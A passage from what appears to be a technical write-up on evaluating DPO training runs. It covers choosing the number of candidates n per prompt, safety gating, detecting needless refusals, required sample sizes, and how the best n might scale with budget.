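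A judge that wasn't used to choose the pairs should therefore compare the trained policies, correcting for length. If the results of two cells are too close to tell apart, the smaller *n* is safer because the scorer is less likely to select a candidate it has overrated when there are fewer to choose from.

Safety works better as a condition that every cell must meet than as part of an average score, where a gain in helpfulness could hide a loss in safety. The test should include harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, to catch both unsafe answers and needless refusals. Small tests miss many changes in safety, since detecting a rise in unsafe answers from 3% to 5% with 80% probability takes about 1,500 requests per policy.

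The last step is to test the two best-performing values of *n* again at about four times the budget. *B* doesn't appear in the condition for the best *n*, so the formula predicts the same *n* at every budget if *a* is constant. But Cheng and colleagues found that the best *n* rises with the budget on checkable tasks. The same would happen in DPO if *a* fell as the number of prompts, *m*, grew. For example, if the gain grows with ln(*m*/1,000), *a* is 0.43 at 10,000 prompts and 0.22 at 100,000. With *t*/*c* = 1.33, the best *n* rises from 8 to about 30, if the scorer is still reliable at that *n*.
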